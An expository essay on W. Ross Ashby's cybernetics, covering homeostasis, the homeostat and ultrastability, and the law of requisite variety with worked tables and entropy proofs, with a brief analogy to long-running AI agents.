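# Requisite variety and viability: what a system needs to survive a changing environment

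## What a system must do to survive a changing environment

Under the law of requisite variety, roughly, a system can hold its condition steady against many kinds of disturbance only if it has enough different responses to them. The law comes from W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a book on the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Ashby, a British psychiatrist who ran the research at Barnwood House, a mental hospital in Gloucester, hoped the book would help doctors restore normal function to patients "of fearful complexity". The law is part of a wider theory of viability, which is a system's ability to keep the quantities its survival depends on within limits, over time, under the disturbances that occur. Two practical questions are how a system should divide its effort between working well under present conditions and preparing for different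 ones, and how much of a theory Ashby developed for brains and thermostats can guide the design of AI agents that have to run for days.

The idea began in physiology, where the American Walter Cannon gave the name homeostasis to the way a body keeps its internal conditions roughly steady while its surroundings change. A person sweats in the heat and shivers in the cold, and their blood temperature hardly changes. Cannon's *The Wisdom of the Body* (1932) covers the regulation of temperature, water, sugar, proteins and oxygen supply, along with hunger and thirst. Ashby thought that Cannon had dealt adequately with the inside of the body, but that a much larger book remained to be written on outward behaviour, such as hunting for food or escaping a predator, as regulation of the same kind.

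### Survival as staying inside a set

Before anything else Ashby needed an exact meaning for "survival", and he got it from a mouse and a cat. List every state that the mouse could be in, M₁ to Mₙ: its postures, its temperatures, two ears or one. Pick out the states M₁ to Mₖ that count as a living mouse. The cat's attack is then an operation, C, that turns each state into some other state. The mouse has survived if it started in a living state and C took it to a living state, and a mouse skilled enough to survive every time is one for which

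C(Mᵢ) lies in {M₁, …, Mₖ} for every i from 1 to k.

Suppose the mouse has ten possible states, five of them living. Then C(M₇) = M₉ means that a dead mouse stays dead, while C(M₈) = M₄ would bring a dead mouse back to life. The condition in the formula is also the definition of a stable set in the mathematics of machines, so any theorem about stability also applies to survival.

The living states are usually those in which certain measurable quantities, which Ashby calls the essential variables, stay within physiological limits. Body temperature is one for a mammal, and cash plays the same role for a firm. The values of these variables that are compatible with survival, or with an engineer's goal, form the acceptable set, which Ashby writes as η (the Greek letter eta). The theory takes η as given. For example, no theorem about regulation can determine whether a particular animal must stay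 dry, like a cat, or wet, like a fish.

A disturbance, D, is anything that would push the essential variables, E, out of the acceptable set, η, if the system did nothing. It reaches them through an environment, T, which for Ashby means the outside world plus anything inside the system that the regulator has to treat as given. The regulator, R, is the part whose responses keep the disturbance from pushing E out of η. If disturbance d occurs and the regulator responds with r, the environment determines the outcome, e = T(d, r). Regulation succeeds if the regulator's rule for choosing responses, also written R, keeps T(d, R(d)) inside η for every d that actually occurs.

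In a laboratory water bath with a thermostat, the essential variable is the water temperature, and η might be the range from 36 to 37 °C. The disturbances are cold flasks, draughts and patches of sunlight. For an aeroplane on automatic pilot, E has three components (yaw, pitch and roll), and the disturbances include gusts, uneven engine thrust and passengers walking about. The boundary of a system's defences is partly a matter of choice. Ashby includes the rabbit's burrow, the hermit crab's shell and the swordsman's sword, although none of these is part of a body.

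A good regulator blocks information about disturbances. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* illustrates this with a buyer who runs two water baths for a day against similar disturbances and then compares their temperature records. Bath B is better because no one could tell from its record when something warm or cold came along, whereas the buyer can tell from bath A's. Similarly, an air conditioner works well if a person in the room with the blinds drawn can't tell what the weather is like outside. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* contrasts regulation with communication, which aims to carry as much of the variation as possible from one end of a line to the other.

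Ashby adds a condition to the test: the record must be flat and also lie within the acceptable range η. A bath stuck at 20 °C is useless, even though its temperature carries no information about the draughts. The test is also stricter than survival requires. If the temperature varies between 36.1 and 36.9 °C as the door opens and shuts, the record carries some information about the door, but the water stays within η.

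A tortoise blocks disturbances with its shell, which keeps almost all bites and blows from reaching the soft tissue without the tortoise having to tell them apart. Tree bark, a seal's blubber and the human skull work in the same passive way. Physiologists call this buffering, and Life Lines' *Historical perspectives on homeostasis* (2019) gives the example of hair, which helps to prevent heat loss. The tortoise has to carry the shell's full weight even when there is no danger, and the shell can't stop a blow that is too strong for its thickness.

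Ashby contrasts the tortoise with a fencer in a deadly duel, who wears no armour and relies on parrying. This active defence requires him to watch his opponent and to have a stock of different parries, because the one that stops a thrust at the chest will not stop a cut at the head. If he fences well, his blood volume at the end is about what it would have been without a duel. Information about the duel has flowed freely into his eyes and sword arm but has not reached essential variables such as his blood volume.

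Ashby explains why the higher animals have sensitive skins, and why they play and explore, even though this exposes them to more of the outside variation that threatens them. Variation does harm when it passes straight through the environment to the essential variables. To cancel that harm, the regulator needs the variation that reaches it through the senses. An animal therefore gains by closing the direct route and taking in more variation through its senses.

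### Counting disturbances and responses

Judging whether the fencer has enough parries requires a way to count them. Ashby's measure is variety, the number of distinguishable elements in a set. A semaphore with two arms, each of which can take eight positions, has 8 × 8 = 64 combinations, but an observer too far away to tell which arm is which can distinguish only 36. Variety therefore depends on the observer, and a regulator that cannot tell two disturbances apart has to give both the same response, however different their effects.

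Counts of independent possibilities multiply and become unwieldy, so Ashby often measures variety in bits, using the base-2 logarithm of the count. A pack of 52 cards has a variety of log₂ 52 ≈ 5.7 bits. Five yes-or-no questions are too few to identify a card for certain (2⁵ = 32), but six are enough (2⁶ = 64). Bits from independent distinctions can be added, so if a farmer can distinguish eight breeds of chick (3 bits) and his wife can tell the sexes apart (1 bit), together they can sort chicks into sixteen classes (4 bits).

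An environment usually takes on fewer states than are conceivable. British traffic lights have three lamps, each lit or unlit, so eight combinations are conceivable (3 bits), but the lights show only four of them (2 bits). Ashby calls this shortfall a constraint. Constraints make a regulator's task easier. A driver, for example, needs rules for only four signals instead of eight.

A plain count treats a daily event and a rare one alike. Entropy, the measure that the American mathematician Claude Shannon devised for communication engineering, is the version of variety for unequal probabilities. For possibilities with probabilities p₁ to pₙ it is

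H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ).

Ashby calculates the entropy, H, of traffic lights that show red for 25 seconds, red and yellow for 5, green for 25 and yellow for 5. A motorist arriving at a random moment meets the four signals with probabilities of about 0.42, 0.08, 0.42 and 0.08, so H = 2 × 0.5257 + 2 × 0.2915 ≈ 1.63 bits. If all four signals lasted equally long, H would be log₂ 4 = 2 bits, which equals the variety and is the maximum for four possibilities.

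The choice between a plain count and entropy can matter a good deal for survival. A disturbance with a probability of one in a thousand contributes only about 0.01 bits to the entropy, but if it is lethal, the system still needs a response to it. A plain count gives it the same weight as any other disturbance. Ashby also warned biologists to apply Shannon's results with caution, partly because the entropy of a source that produces events over time assumes that the source has run long enough for the events to settle into steady proportions. In a changing environment, they may never do so.

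The law of requisite variety sets a lower limit on the variety of outcomes. This limit depends on the variety of the disturbances and the variety of the regulator's responses.

### Acting before the harm or after it

Regulation is anticipatory when the regulator responds to the disturbance itself, before the essential variables have moved. A mouse, for example, runs for its hole when a cat approaches, before it is hurt. Physiologists call this feedforward; an example from Life Lines is the release of digestive enzymes at the sight of food. Error-driven regulation, or feedback, responds to a deviation in the essential variable. A water bath's thermostat cannot detect a cold flask approaching, so it turns on the heater only once the water has begun to cool. Similarly, people who move to high altitudes grow more red blood cells only once their tissues are short of oxygen.

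Anticipation works only if news of the disturbance travels faster than the harm. Ashby lists some ways organisms and economies have gained speed: the myelin sheath, which makes nerve signals travel faster; the sense of smell; and the telegraph cable, which lets a port prepare for a ship with a perishable cargo. Anticipation also depends on recognising the threat. A mouse that runs from cats but doesn't respond to an owl's shadow is still exposed to owls.

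Error-driven regulation asks for much less. The bath needs no catalogue of causes, since a flask, a draught and an open door all show up as falling temperature and the same heater deals with all of them. But it has a ceiling. An error-driven regulator gets its information about disturbances only through their effect on the essential variable, so the better it holds that variable still, the less information it receives about what it has to counteract. Perfect constancy would cut the supply off altogether. A regulator of this kind therefore always lets a little of the disturbance through. In a water bath a tenth of a degree costs nothing. For the mouse, the first error may well be fatal. (Ashby's ultrastability adds a slower loop, in which an error of this kind changes the system's own settings.)

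### Present conditions and different ones

In all these examples the list of possible disturbances stays the same. When the list changes, a system has two jobs, and they compete for the same means. Take a bakery beside a railway station, with the cash in its account as its essential variable. The owner can spend her spare hours and money on improving her current trade by getting a faster oven, buying flour in bulk from a single supplier, baking fewer of the loaves that sell slowly, and matching shifts to the morning trains. This is internal optimisation, in which a system improves its performance with present means under present conditions. Or she can spend them on reading the council's planning notices, trying out a delivery round, and keeping a second supplier who charges more. This is environmental adaptation, in which a system detects that conditions have changed or will change, and alters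 its means to suit.

The baker can't use the same hour for both the oven and the delivery round, and some of the savings also remove responses she would need later. Every product or supplier she drops leaves her with fewer possible responses, but as long as the trains run, the accounts show only the gain. If the station then shuts for two years, she will discover that she needed those responses when her takings fall. By that time she is regulating by error, with little cash left to build a new trade. She can also make the opposite mistake, spending every afternoon preparing for a closure that never comes and going broke while the trains are still running. The right split depends on how likely the closure is, how much warning she would get and how long she could last without the commuters, and she probably knows none of these precisely.

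The same question arises for an AI agent on a long run. An AI agent is a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text, running in a loop. The model reads the results so far, chooses an action towards some goal, such as searching the web or running code, and repeats this with the new result. It can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The software around the model, known as the scaffold or harness, supplies its tools, memory, checks and prompts, and so largely determines what is in the window. Notes in a file can extend what the model is able to do, much as paper does for a person. Ashby remarked that someone who multiplies 287 by 419 with a pencil is sending information from brain to brain by way of the page. In a ten-minute run, everything relevant may fit in the window, and the surroundings hardly change. Over days or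 weeks, other people edit the files the agent is working on, a website it relies on changes its layout, and the person who set the task revises it. The original instructions may also have dropped out of the window unless the scaffold has kept them. Checking its notes and plan against the current situation takes time away from the task, but an agent that never checks can keep working efficiently on something nobody needs any more.

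## The homeostat and adaptation by changing one's own settings (1940–1960)

Ashby wanted to know how a machine, which does only what its construction makes it do, could adapt to a disturbance that its designer had not foreseen. He wrote a 196-page booklet, *The Origin of Adaptation* (1941), and gave his full answer in *Design for a Brain* (1952).

Ashby's standard example is a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may walk almost into the flames, spit at them or dab at them with a paw. Later it sits where the fire warms it without burning it. Physiologists had good evidence that the brain works like a machine, so something mechanical must have changed in the kitten's brain. Ashby asked why such changes are usually for the better. Giving each nerve cell the "correct" behaviour would not explain this, because what is correct for one part depends on what the others are doing. For example,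 if an engine driver closes the throttle by bending his elbow, the same movement opens it when he stands on the other side of the cab.

Ashby's answer relies on what he called step-functions, quantities that hold one value for a long time and then jump to another, like the position of a switch. Every jump has a cause, but someone who can't see the switches will see the machine's behaviour change from one regular pattern to another for no visible reason. A fully determinate machine can therefore seem to change spontaneously. Ashby argued that animals must contain step-functions too, although he admitted that direct evidence for them in living tissue was "almost entirely lacking".

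### How the homeostat worked

In 1948 Ashby finished a machine built on this principle, the homeostat. It has four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet that can swing to either side of center. A wire on the magnet dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, and picks up a voltage that depends on how far the magnet has swung. A valve (an electronic amplifier) turns the voltage into an output current roughly proportional to the swing.

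Each unit sends its current to the other three and back to itself, and the incoming currents pass through coils that push the magnet one way or the other. Before reaching a coil, each current passes through two controls, one that sets its direction and one that sets how much of it gets through. The four units have four coils each, which makes 16 connections and 32 controls. Under some settings, if someone pushes one magnet aside, all the magnets move in a way that brings it back to the centre, but under others they drive one another away from the centre faster and faster.

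To make this ordinary regulator change its own settings, Ashby gave each unit a stepping switch that could take over from the hand controls. Each switch has 25 positions, and he took their values from a printed table of random numbers. The four switches together have 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. When a magnet swings about 45° from the centre, a relay closes and that unit's switch moves to a new position every two or three seconds until the magnet comes back inside the limit.

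The four magnet positions are the machine's essential variables, and the positions within 45° of the centre are its acceptable set. A fast loop runs through the magnets and coils and corrects everyday disturbances. A slow loop runs through the relays and switches and acts only when the fast loop has failed to keep a magnet within its limits. Ashby called this arrangement ultrastability.

Ashby's simplest record comes from a single unit acting on itself through its stepping switch. The first setting is stable, and when Ashby pushes the magnet aside, it returns. He then reverses the connection between output and input, so the current that used to pull the magnet back now pushes it further out. The magnet passes its limit, the relay closes, and the switch steps to its next position, which happens to suit the reversed connection. The magnet returns to the centre and the switch stops. Ashby then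 reverses the connection again, which makes the new setting wrong. This time the switch goes through three positions that leave the magnet running away before a fourth brings it back. He pushes the magnet once more as a check, and it returns.

The switch moves to the next position without calculating which one to try, and stops at the first that keeps the magnet within limits, even if a later one would work better. The machine divides its effort between present and different conditions very simply, by keeping its current settings as long as they work and looking for others only after they fail. The number of distinct settings also limits what the machine can cope with, and Ashby later generalized this limit in the law of requisite variety.

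Ashby concluded that a system exposed to frequent small disturbances tends to end up with robust settings. If the first adequate setting lets the essential variables come to rest close to their limits, a slight disturbance will push them past those limits and restart the search, whereas a setting that holds them near the middle will survive. He could not show this on the homeostat because its magnets always come to rest at the centre.

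### Reversed connections and a glass fibre

Ashby connected two units, then manually reversed the first unit's effect on the second. The magnets ran past their limits, and the first unit's switch moved to a position that reversed the second unit's effect on the first. The two reversals cancelled out, and the pair was stable again. He compared this to a rat that has learned to turn right for food and then has to learn to turn left.

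Ashby's example of an automatic pilot shows the practical difference from ordinary regulation. The automatic pilot keeps an aeroplane level by moving the ailerons, the flaps that control roll. If someone connects the ailerons the wrong way round, it increases every small roll instead of correcting it, and keeps doing so. A homeostat would start with the same mistake, but the growing roll would trigger changes of settings until one of them levelled the plane. Ashby conceded that the homeostat was not well suited to flying, but argued that an ultrastable pilot needs far less careful wiring. By his count, a designer must get at least 1,000 settings right to stabilise an ordinary linear system of 1,000 variables, while an ultrastable system needs only about six items in its specification. This count leaves out the time the system then spends searching for settings that work, which turns out to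 be the main difficulty.

Ashby also tested the machine with complications he had not thought of until after he had built it. In one test he used three units and joined two of their magnets with a light glass fibre so that they could only move together. The fibre made the stable machine unstable, and the switches stepped until they reached a combination that worked. When he gently lifted the fibre away, the machine became unstable again, because the new settings kept the magnets steady only with the fibre in place. An ultrastable system adapts to whatever conditions hold at the time, including accidental ones, so removing a complication can make it unstable just as adding one can.

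In another run, Ashby acted as an animal trainer. He moved the first magnet, and if the second moved the same way, he "punished" the machine by forcing the third past its limit. After two punishments, the settings had changed so that the second magnet moved the opposite way, and it kept doing so in later tests. Ashby's rule had become part of the machine's environment, and any setting that broke it drove an essential variable out of the acceptable set.

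### How long a blind search takes

The homeostat has four units, while Ashby put the number of nerve cells in a human brain at about 10 billion. To see whether the method could work on a large scale, he imagined a system of 1,000 parts, each with an even chance of succeeding each second, and compared three arrangements.

Suppose first that the parts are so tightly connected that they must all reach the right state on the same trial. The chance of this on any one trial is (1/2)¹⁰⁰⁰, so the average wait is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ trials, or about 10³⁰¹. Ashby calculates that this would take about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries at one trial a second.

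A part with an even chance of success on each trial needs two trials on average. If 1,000 such parts search one after another, and each keeps its successful setting while the next one searches, they need about 2,000 trials in total, or 33 minutes at one trial per second.

In the third arrangement, all the parts search at the same time, and each stops when it succeeds. About half of those still searching succeed on each trial, leaving roughly 500, then 250, then 125, and about one after ten trials. The chance that all 1,000 have succeeded within k trials is (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)¹⁰⁰⁰. The average wait for the last part is therefore the sum of 1 − (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)¹⁰⁰⁰ over k = 0, 1, 2, …, which is about 11 trials.

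Ashby's figures for the second and third arrangements are wrong. He gives about 8 minutes and about half a second, but his own formulas (N/p and 1/p, for N parts with probability p) give 2,000 seconds and 2 seconds. He seems to have multiplied by a half where he should have divided by it. Even 2 seconds is too short, because 1/p is the average wait for a single part, and the slowest of 1,000 takes longer. He makes a similar mistake with car number plates. Seeing ten cars in a row whose final digits run from 0 to 9 in order takes about 10,000,000,000 cars. If other cars are allowed in between, it takes about 100, where Ashby gives "about fifty". These corrections don't affect his conclusion, because half an hour is still vastly shorter than 10²⁹¹ centuries.

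The difference is whether the system keeps partial successes. To keep them, each part needs its own test of success, and the search in one part must not upset another that has already succeeded. Crystals grow this way, since a molecule can join a crystal whatever the molecules still in solution are doing. A crystal could never form if billions of molecules had to fall into place at once.

### Why the parts must be partly separate

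Full connection also destroys earlier adaptations. If the homeostat adapts to environment A and then to environment B, adapting to B changes the switches that held the solution for A. When A returns, the machine has to adapt from scratch. Ashby points out that a child, by contrast, does not forget two times two when learning two times three.

One way round this is to find a single setting that suits both environments. Ashby reversed one of the homeostat's connections from time to time, and the switches came to rest at a position that was stable in both cases. But the search time rises very quickly with the number of environments. If one setting in ten suits each environment, only one in 10ᴺ suits N of them. A system that needs one second on average to adapt to one environment would need 100 seconds for three, and about 3.2 billion centuries for twenty.

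Complete separation avoids the problem. Parts that never affect one another can learn quickly and keep what they learn, but one part's learning is no use to the others, and they cannot coordinate. Ashby cites an experiment in which the zoologist G. Parker fed a sea anemone meat and filter paper soaked in meat juice on one side of its mouth. After about eight or ten trials, that side took only the meat. When Parker moved to the other side, it accepted the paper until it had gone through its own trials. A driver can treat steering, accelerator and gears as separate skills on an empty road, but must combine them at a sharp corner.

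Ashby therefore proposed subsystems that affect one another only some of the time. Many quantities, such as the pressure on a brake pedal, change only now and then. Ashby proved that two subsystems are independent if and only if the quantities that link them stay constant, forming a "wall of constancies" between them. An old adaptation survives new learning only if such a wall separates the variables active in the old response from the settings that changed during the new learning.

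Ashby called a system of ultrastable parts with such intermittent links multistable. The difficulty of stabilising it depends less on its size than on how much of it is active at one time. He measured this difficulty by the proportion of possible settings that fail. By this measure, a system of N variables with k active on average is as difficult to stabilise as a fully connected system of k variables, other things being equal.

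The homeostat could show this on a small scale. Ashby put bars across two of the water troughs, so that unit 1 interacted with unit 2 when its magnet was on one side of the centre and with unit 3 when it was on the other. The first setting was unstable with unit 2. The next was stable with unit 2 but not unit 3, and the one after that was stable with unit 3 but not unit 2. Two steps later the switch reached a position that was stable with both, and it stayed there. A part that interacts with several others at different times still needs a setting that works with all of them, so separation shortens the search only where such shared parts are few. A 1956 entry in *Volume 20 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* records what he considered a better proof that learning parts must be separate.

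The proof applies to settings that stay in place between tasks. A machine could instead store its settings for A separately and restore them when A returned, but it would need a way to recognise A. The homeostat has no separate store and cannot recognise A.

### Objections, and a robot with inverted vision

Many readers object that random search is a poor account of intelligence. Complexity Digest's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (2022), a note on one of Ashby's later papers, attributes everything new in the homeostat's behaviour to randomisation at its upper level. Ashby would have agreed. He defined trial and error as a process in which each trial is merely different from the one before it, and he compared it to natural selection. He defended blind search on the grounds that it is practical in small subsystems and that simple animals also adapt by trying one thing after another.

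But in his main animal example, the trials are much less blind than the machine's. The biologist H. S. Jennings released grains of carmine dye over *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube. The animal first bent to one side, then briefly reversed the water current that carries in its food, and then contracted into the tube, where it was safe but could not feed. These reactions usually came in the same order, starting with the least disruptive. If the dye was still there when the animal came out, it contracted again at once without repeating the earlier steps, and after many contractions it broke loose and swam away. Unlike the homeostat's switches, the animal makes its trials in an order presumably set by natural selection, and it retains some trace of what has already failed.

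This kind of search also works only if the system can survive its errors. Ashby pointed out that if one position of the magnets released a powerful spring that dragged them out of their limits, the homeostat would do nothing to avoid that position. The pause between trials must also be long enough for a good setting to take effect, but short enough to keep a bad one from doing serious damage. Ashby replied that animals fail in the same circumstances, as when a pike chasing minnows hits a sheet of glass. That is a fair reply if the aim is to copy a brain, faults included, but someone who wants a system to survive would do better to add the kind of anticipation that makes a mouse run before the cat arrives.

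There is no guarantee that a suitable setting exists. In the 1960 edition of his book, Ashby claimed that all isolated determinate systems move towards equilibrium. The notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* calls this an overstatement, because some chaotic, energy-conserving systems wander through almost all their possible states without settling. Ultrastability doesn't depend on the general claim. An ultrastable system keeps searching until it reaches a setting that works, if it ever does.

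Another objection is that Ashby himself chose the homeostat's 45° limits. He showed that moving the limits changes the goal. He answered that in animals, natural selection has put the limits in the genes. He described a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. As a small child she had broken an arm without complaint and leaned unconcernedly against a hot stove. She had the same bodily needs as other children but lacked the signal that should have changed her behaviour.

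Ezequiel Di Paolo, a researcher on adaptive systems at the University of Sussex, found a gap in the idea of an essential variable. In *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, Di Paolo (2006) asked how an essential variable can go out of bounds without causing death, and in what sense it was essential if the system survives. Ashby had partly answered this by placing the point that triggers new settings well inside the point that kills. The system can then respond before the damage is fatal, but someone or something still has to put the trigger point in the right place.

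Di Paolo had earlier applied the limits to individual nerve cells in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000). He simulated robots that steer towards lights using a small neural network. When a neuron's activity goes too high or too low, its connections become open to change. Di Paolo bred the robots with normal vision by artificial evolution, selecting those that reached a series of lights while keeping their neurons within bounds. He then swapped their left and right sensors. The robots' behaviour broke down and their connections began to change, and eventually they approached lights again. *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with* (2010), which builds on this model, describes it as a minimal version of J. G. Taylor's 1962 psychological experiment on human adaptation.

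The experiment partly addresses the complaint about blind search, because each neuron has its own test and changes only its own connections, so the network can adjust in many places at once. It is less clear why the robots return to the lights. Their essential variables are the activity levels of their neurons, and a robot that sat still might also keep those levels moderate. The recovery presumably depends on the artificial evolution, which favoured networks in which moderate activity and light-seeking occurred together.

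Di Paolo also chose the bounds himself. *Need is All You Need* (2022), which discusses his robots among other earlier work, objects that builders had added any homeostatic features in such systems "from the outside-in". Real nervous systems raise a further difficulty. Stolting and Beer (2025) point out in *When Can Activity-Dependent Homeostatic Plasticity Maintain Circuit-Level Dynamic Properties with Local Activity Information?* that circuits that control behaviour must often do more than maintain a reasonable level of activity. A walking circuit, for example, also needs the right rhythm, and without it the animal could fall over even if every neuron stayed within its bounds.

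## The law of requisite variety (1956–1958)

A homeostat can find only the settings that its switches provide, however long it searches. Ashby worked out a general limit of this kind in chapter 11 of *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. He set regulation aside at first and described a game between two players.

### A game with a table

The players, D and R, can both see this table:

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
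| Row 1 | b | a | c |
| Row 2 | a | c | b |
| Row 3 | c | b | a |

D first picks a row. R, knowing the row, then picks a column. The outcome is the letter where the two meet, and R wins if that letter is *a*.

R can win every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Other sets of answers would force b every time or c every time. But R can't do this by sticking to one column, because each column holds three different letters. To keep the outcome constant, R needs three moves and has to know which row D has picked.

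Ashby's next table has five rows and four columns:

| | α | β | γ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | b | d | a | a |
| Row 2 | a | d | a | d |
| Row 3 | d | a | a | a |
| Row 4 | d | b | a | b |
| Row 5 | d | a | b | d |

R can still force *a* using only two of the four columns, since γ gives *a* in the first four rows and β gives it in the fifth. If the target is *b*, R loses whenever D picks row 2 or row 3. If the target is *c*, R always loses, because *c* is not in the table.

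Column γ does most of R's work here by giving the same outcome for four different rows. To find out what R has to do without such help, Ashby considered tables in which no outcome occurs twice in the same column. If R keeps to one column in a table of this kind, every difference between D's moves shows up in the outcomes. Here is an example with nine rows and three columns:

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
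| Row 1 | a | b | c |
| Row 2 | b | c | a |
| Row 3 | c | a | b |
| Row 4 | d | e | f |
| Row 5 | e | f | d |
| Row 6 | f | d | e |
| Row 7 | g | h | i |
| Row 8 | h | i | g |
| Row 9 | i | g | h |

Suppose R wants as few different outcomes as possible. R can get a in row 1 with α, in row 2 with γ and in row 3 with β. Each column contains a only once, so R has to accept a new letter in row 4. R can get d in rows 4 to 6 and g in rows 7 to 9, for a total of three outcomes.

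No other choice of columns does better. Each letter occurs at most once in each of the three columns, so R can use it in at most three rows, and covering nine rows takes at least three letters. In general, with r rows and c columns, R can't reduce the number of outcomes below r/c, rounded up to a whole number. R may well do worse. If all 27 cells held different letters, nine outcomes would remain whichever columns R picked.

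Taking base-2 logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. With V(D) for the variety of D's moves in bits, V(R) for that of R's moves and V(O) for that of the outcomes,

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R).

This is the law of requisite variety, which Ashby summarized as "only variety can destroy variety". In the example, V(D) is log₂ 9 ≈ 3.170 bits and V(R) is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, so the variety of the outcomes is at least 1.585 bits, or three outcomes. If R is already doing as well as the table allows, only more moves can reduce the number of outcomes further.

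Ashby then related the game back to regulation. D's moves are the disturbances, R is the regulator, the table is the environment T, and the outcomes are values of the essential variables. If the acceptable set η contains m outcomes, each response can deal with at most m disturbances, so r disturbances require at least r/m responses. Three responses are enough for the nine disturbances when a, d and g are all acceptable, but the regulator needs nine if only a is acceptable.

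The table can represent complicated real cases because a single row or column can stand for a combination of things. A cyclist deals with traffic and gusts of wind at once, so each row is a combination of the two. For a railway signalman handling several trains at once, the disturbance is the whole pattern of arrivals, the response is a pattern of signals and points, and η includes the condition that no trains collide.

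### The proof for unequal probabilities

The table treats all of D's moves alike. Ashby gave a second proof, in terms of entropy, for disturbances that arrive repeatedly with different probabilities. It uses conditional entropies such as H(R|D), the uncertainty about R's move that remains once D's move is known. The condition that no outcome repeats within a column becomes H(O|R) ≥ H(D|R), meaning that once R's move is known, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. The proof has four steps.

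1. H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R), because each side equals the entropy of D and R taken together.
2. H(O|R) is at least as large as H(D|R), so H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(O|R).
3. The right-hand side is now the entropy of R and O taken together, which can't exceed H(R) + H(O).
4. Therefore H(O) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

If each disturbance fixes the response, H(R|D) is zero and the result is H(O) ≥ H(D) − H(R), the same form as before. If the responses are independent of the disturbances, H(R|D) equals H(R), the two terms cancel, and the entropy of the outcomes is at least that of the disturbances. A player who chose columns in the nine-row game by rolling a die would therefore not regulate the outcomes at all, despite having the full 1.585 bits of variety.

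*The Law of Requisite Knowledge* credits the systems theorist Arvid Aulin with adding the term H(R|D), a measure of the regulator's ignorance, to the law. It describes the term as implicit in Ashby's table, which does not use probabilities. That description of the table is fair, but the term already appears in Ashby's 1956 entropy proof, where he sets it to zero to find the regulator's best case.

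Ashby also extended the law to environments that do part of the work themselves. Suppose an outcome can occur up to k times in a column. R can then use it in up to k rows per column, or kc rows altogether, so there must be at least r/(kc) outcomes. In bits,

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, where K = log₂ k.

K measures buffering, like that of a tortoise's shell. In Ashby's five-row table, k is 4 because the outcome a occurs four times in column γ. Without the buffering term, two responses to five disturbances would leave at least three outcomes, but with it the minimum is one, which R achieves.

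### Shannon's correction channel

Shannon's Theorem 10, about telephone and telegraph lines, has the same form. A line carries a message with some errors, and an observer who can see both ends sends corrections down a second line. The amount of noise the corrections can remove is at most the capacity of the second line. For example, if noise flips 1% of the digits at random on a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second, the second line needs a capacity of about 81 bits a second. Only about ten digits a second are wrong, but the observer has to convey which of the thousand they are.

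Ashby treated the disturbance as the noise and the regulator as the correction channel. The "message" to be transmitted is constancy, so its entropy is zero. A regulator therefore can't remove more variety than it can transmit from the disturbance to its own actions. Ashby reported in his 1958 paper *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (reprinted in 1991) that he noticed the connection only after he had found the law.

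The two problems differ in how much time they allow. Shannon's engineer can get very close to the limit by encoding long stretches of corrections together, which takes time. A mouse has to respond to each cat as it appears, so it can't gain efficiency by handling several encounters together.

### An insect that passes the test and a general who fails it

One of Ashby's exercises concerns an insect whose optic nerve has 100 fibres, each able to carry 20 bits a second. The insect faces ten dangers, each of which may be present or absent in any second, independently of the others. The dangers have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, so the disturbances come to 10 bits a second. The nerve can carry 100 × 20 = 2,000 bits a second, or 200 times as much.

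In another exercise a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His ten signallers each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter, which gives him 576,000 bits a day, about one-seventeenth of the 10 million he would need for complete regulation. Even with perfect intelligence he could not achieve complete regulation, because he can dictate orders at only 500 bits a minute for 12 hours a day, or 360,000 bits a day.

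If Ashby's figures are right and nothing buffers the general's army against the enemy's moves, the general must fail. The insect's nerve has enough capacity, but that doesn't show the insect will survive. The nerve may carry 2,000 bits a second about leaves and shadows and nothing about a wasp behind the insect. It is also only one link between the danger and the insect's movements, and the narrowest link limits the capacity of the whole chain. Ashby gives examples of narrow links at both ends, such as a driver behind a rain-covered windscreen and a ship whose rudder is stuck. An insect that can fly, freeze or drop has only three responses to 1,024 combinations of danger, however good its eyes are. It must also pick the right response and carry it out in time. Some rows of the table may have no acceptable outcome, as when the insect is stuck in a web and no movement will free it.

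### Why a regulator that works from errors can't be perfect

Error-driven regulators lose their information about a disturbance as they cancel it, and the first game lets us state this limit exactly. Suppose R plays the game many times but no longer sees D's move, and must choose each column based on earlier outcomes.

Someone who knows R's rule and has the full list of outcomes can work out every column R picked. No letter appears twice in a column, so they can also work out every row D picked. There must therefore be at least as many possible lists of outcomes as possible lists of D's moves, which means that R has removed none of the variety over the whole series.

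R can still win nearly every round if D's moves follow a pattern. Suppose D picks a row and stays with it for 100 rounds, and R opens with α. An outcome of b means that D is in row 1, a means row 2 and c means row 3. R can then get a in the other 99 rounds, so only the first outcome varies. But if D picks a new row at random every time, the earlier outcomes don't help R predict the next one, and R will win about a third of the rounds under any rule.

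A thermostat is in much the same position. It can correct for a window that stays open for an hour, because the first drop in temperature is a good predictor of the cooling over the next 59 minutes. It can't correct for a puff of air that has passed before the heater warms up. The bath is buffered against puffs because a large body of water cools slowly.

Ashby thought error-driven regulation was so common because most harm comes by degrees. A land animal passes through many stages of dehydration before it dies of thirst, so it can turn back for water halfway. A regulator can then use information from small errors to prevent large ones.

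### What to do about a shortfall

A regulator can succeed only if V(D) − V(R) − K is no larger than the variety of the set of acceptable outcomes. For example, if a regulator faces 64 disturbances (6 bits) with eight responses (3 bits) and no buffering (K = 0), at least 3 bits of variety will reach the outcomes. If only two outcomes are acceptable (1 bit), the regulator is 2 bits short.

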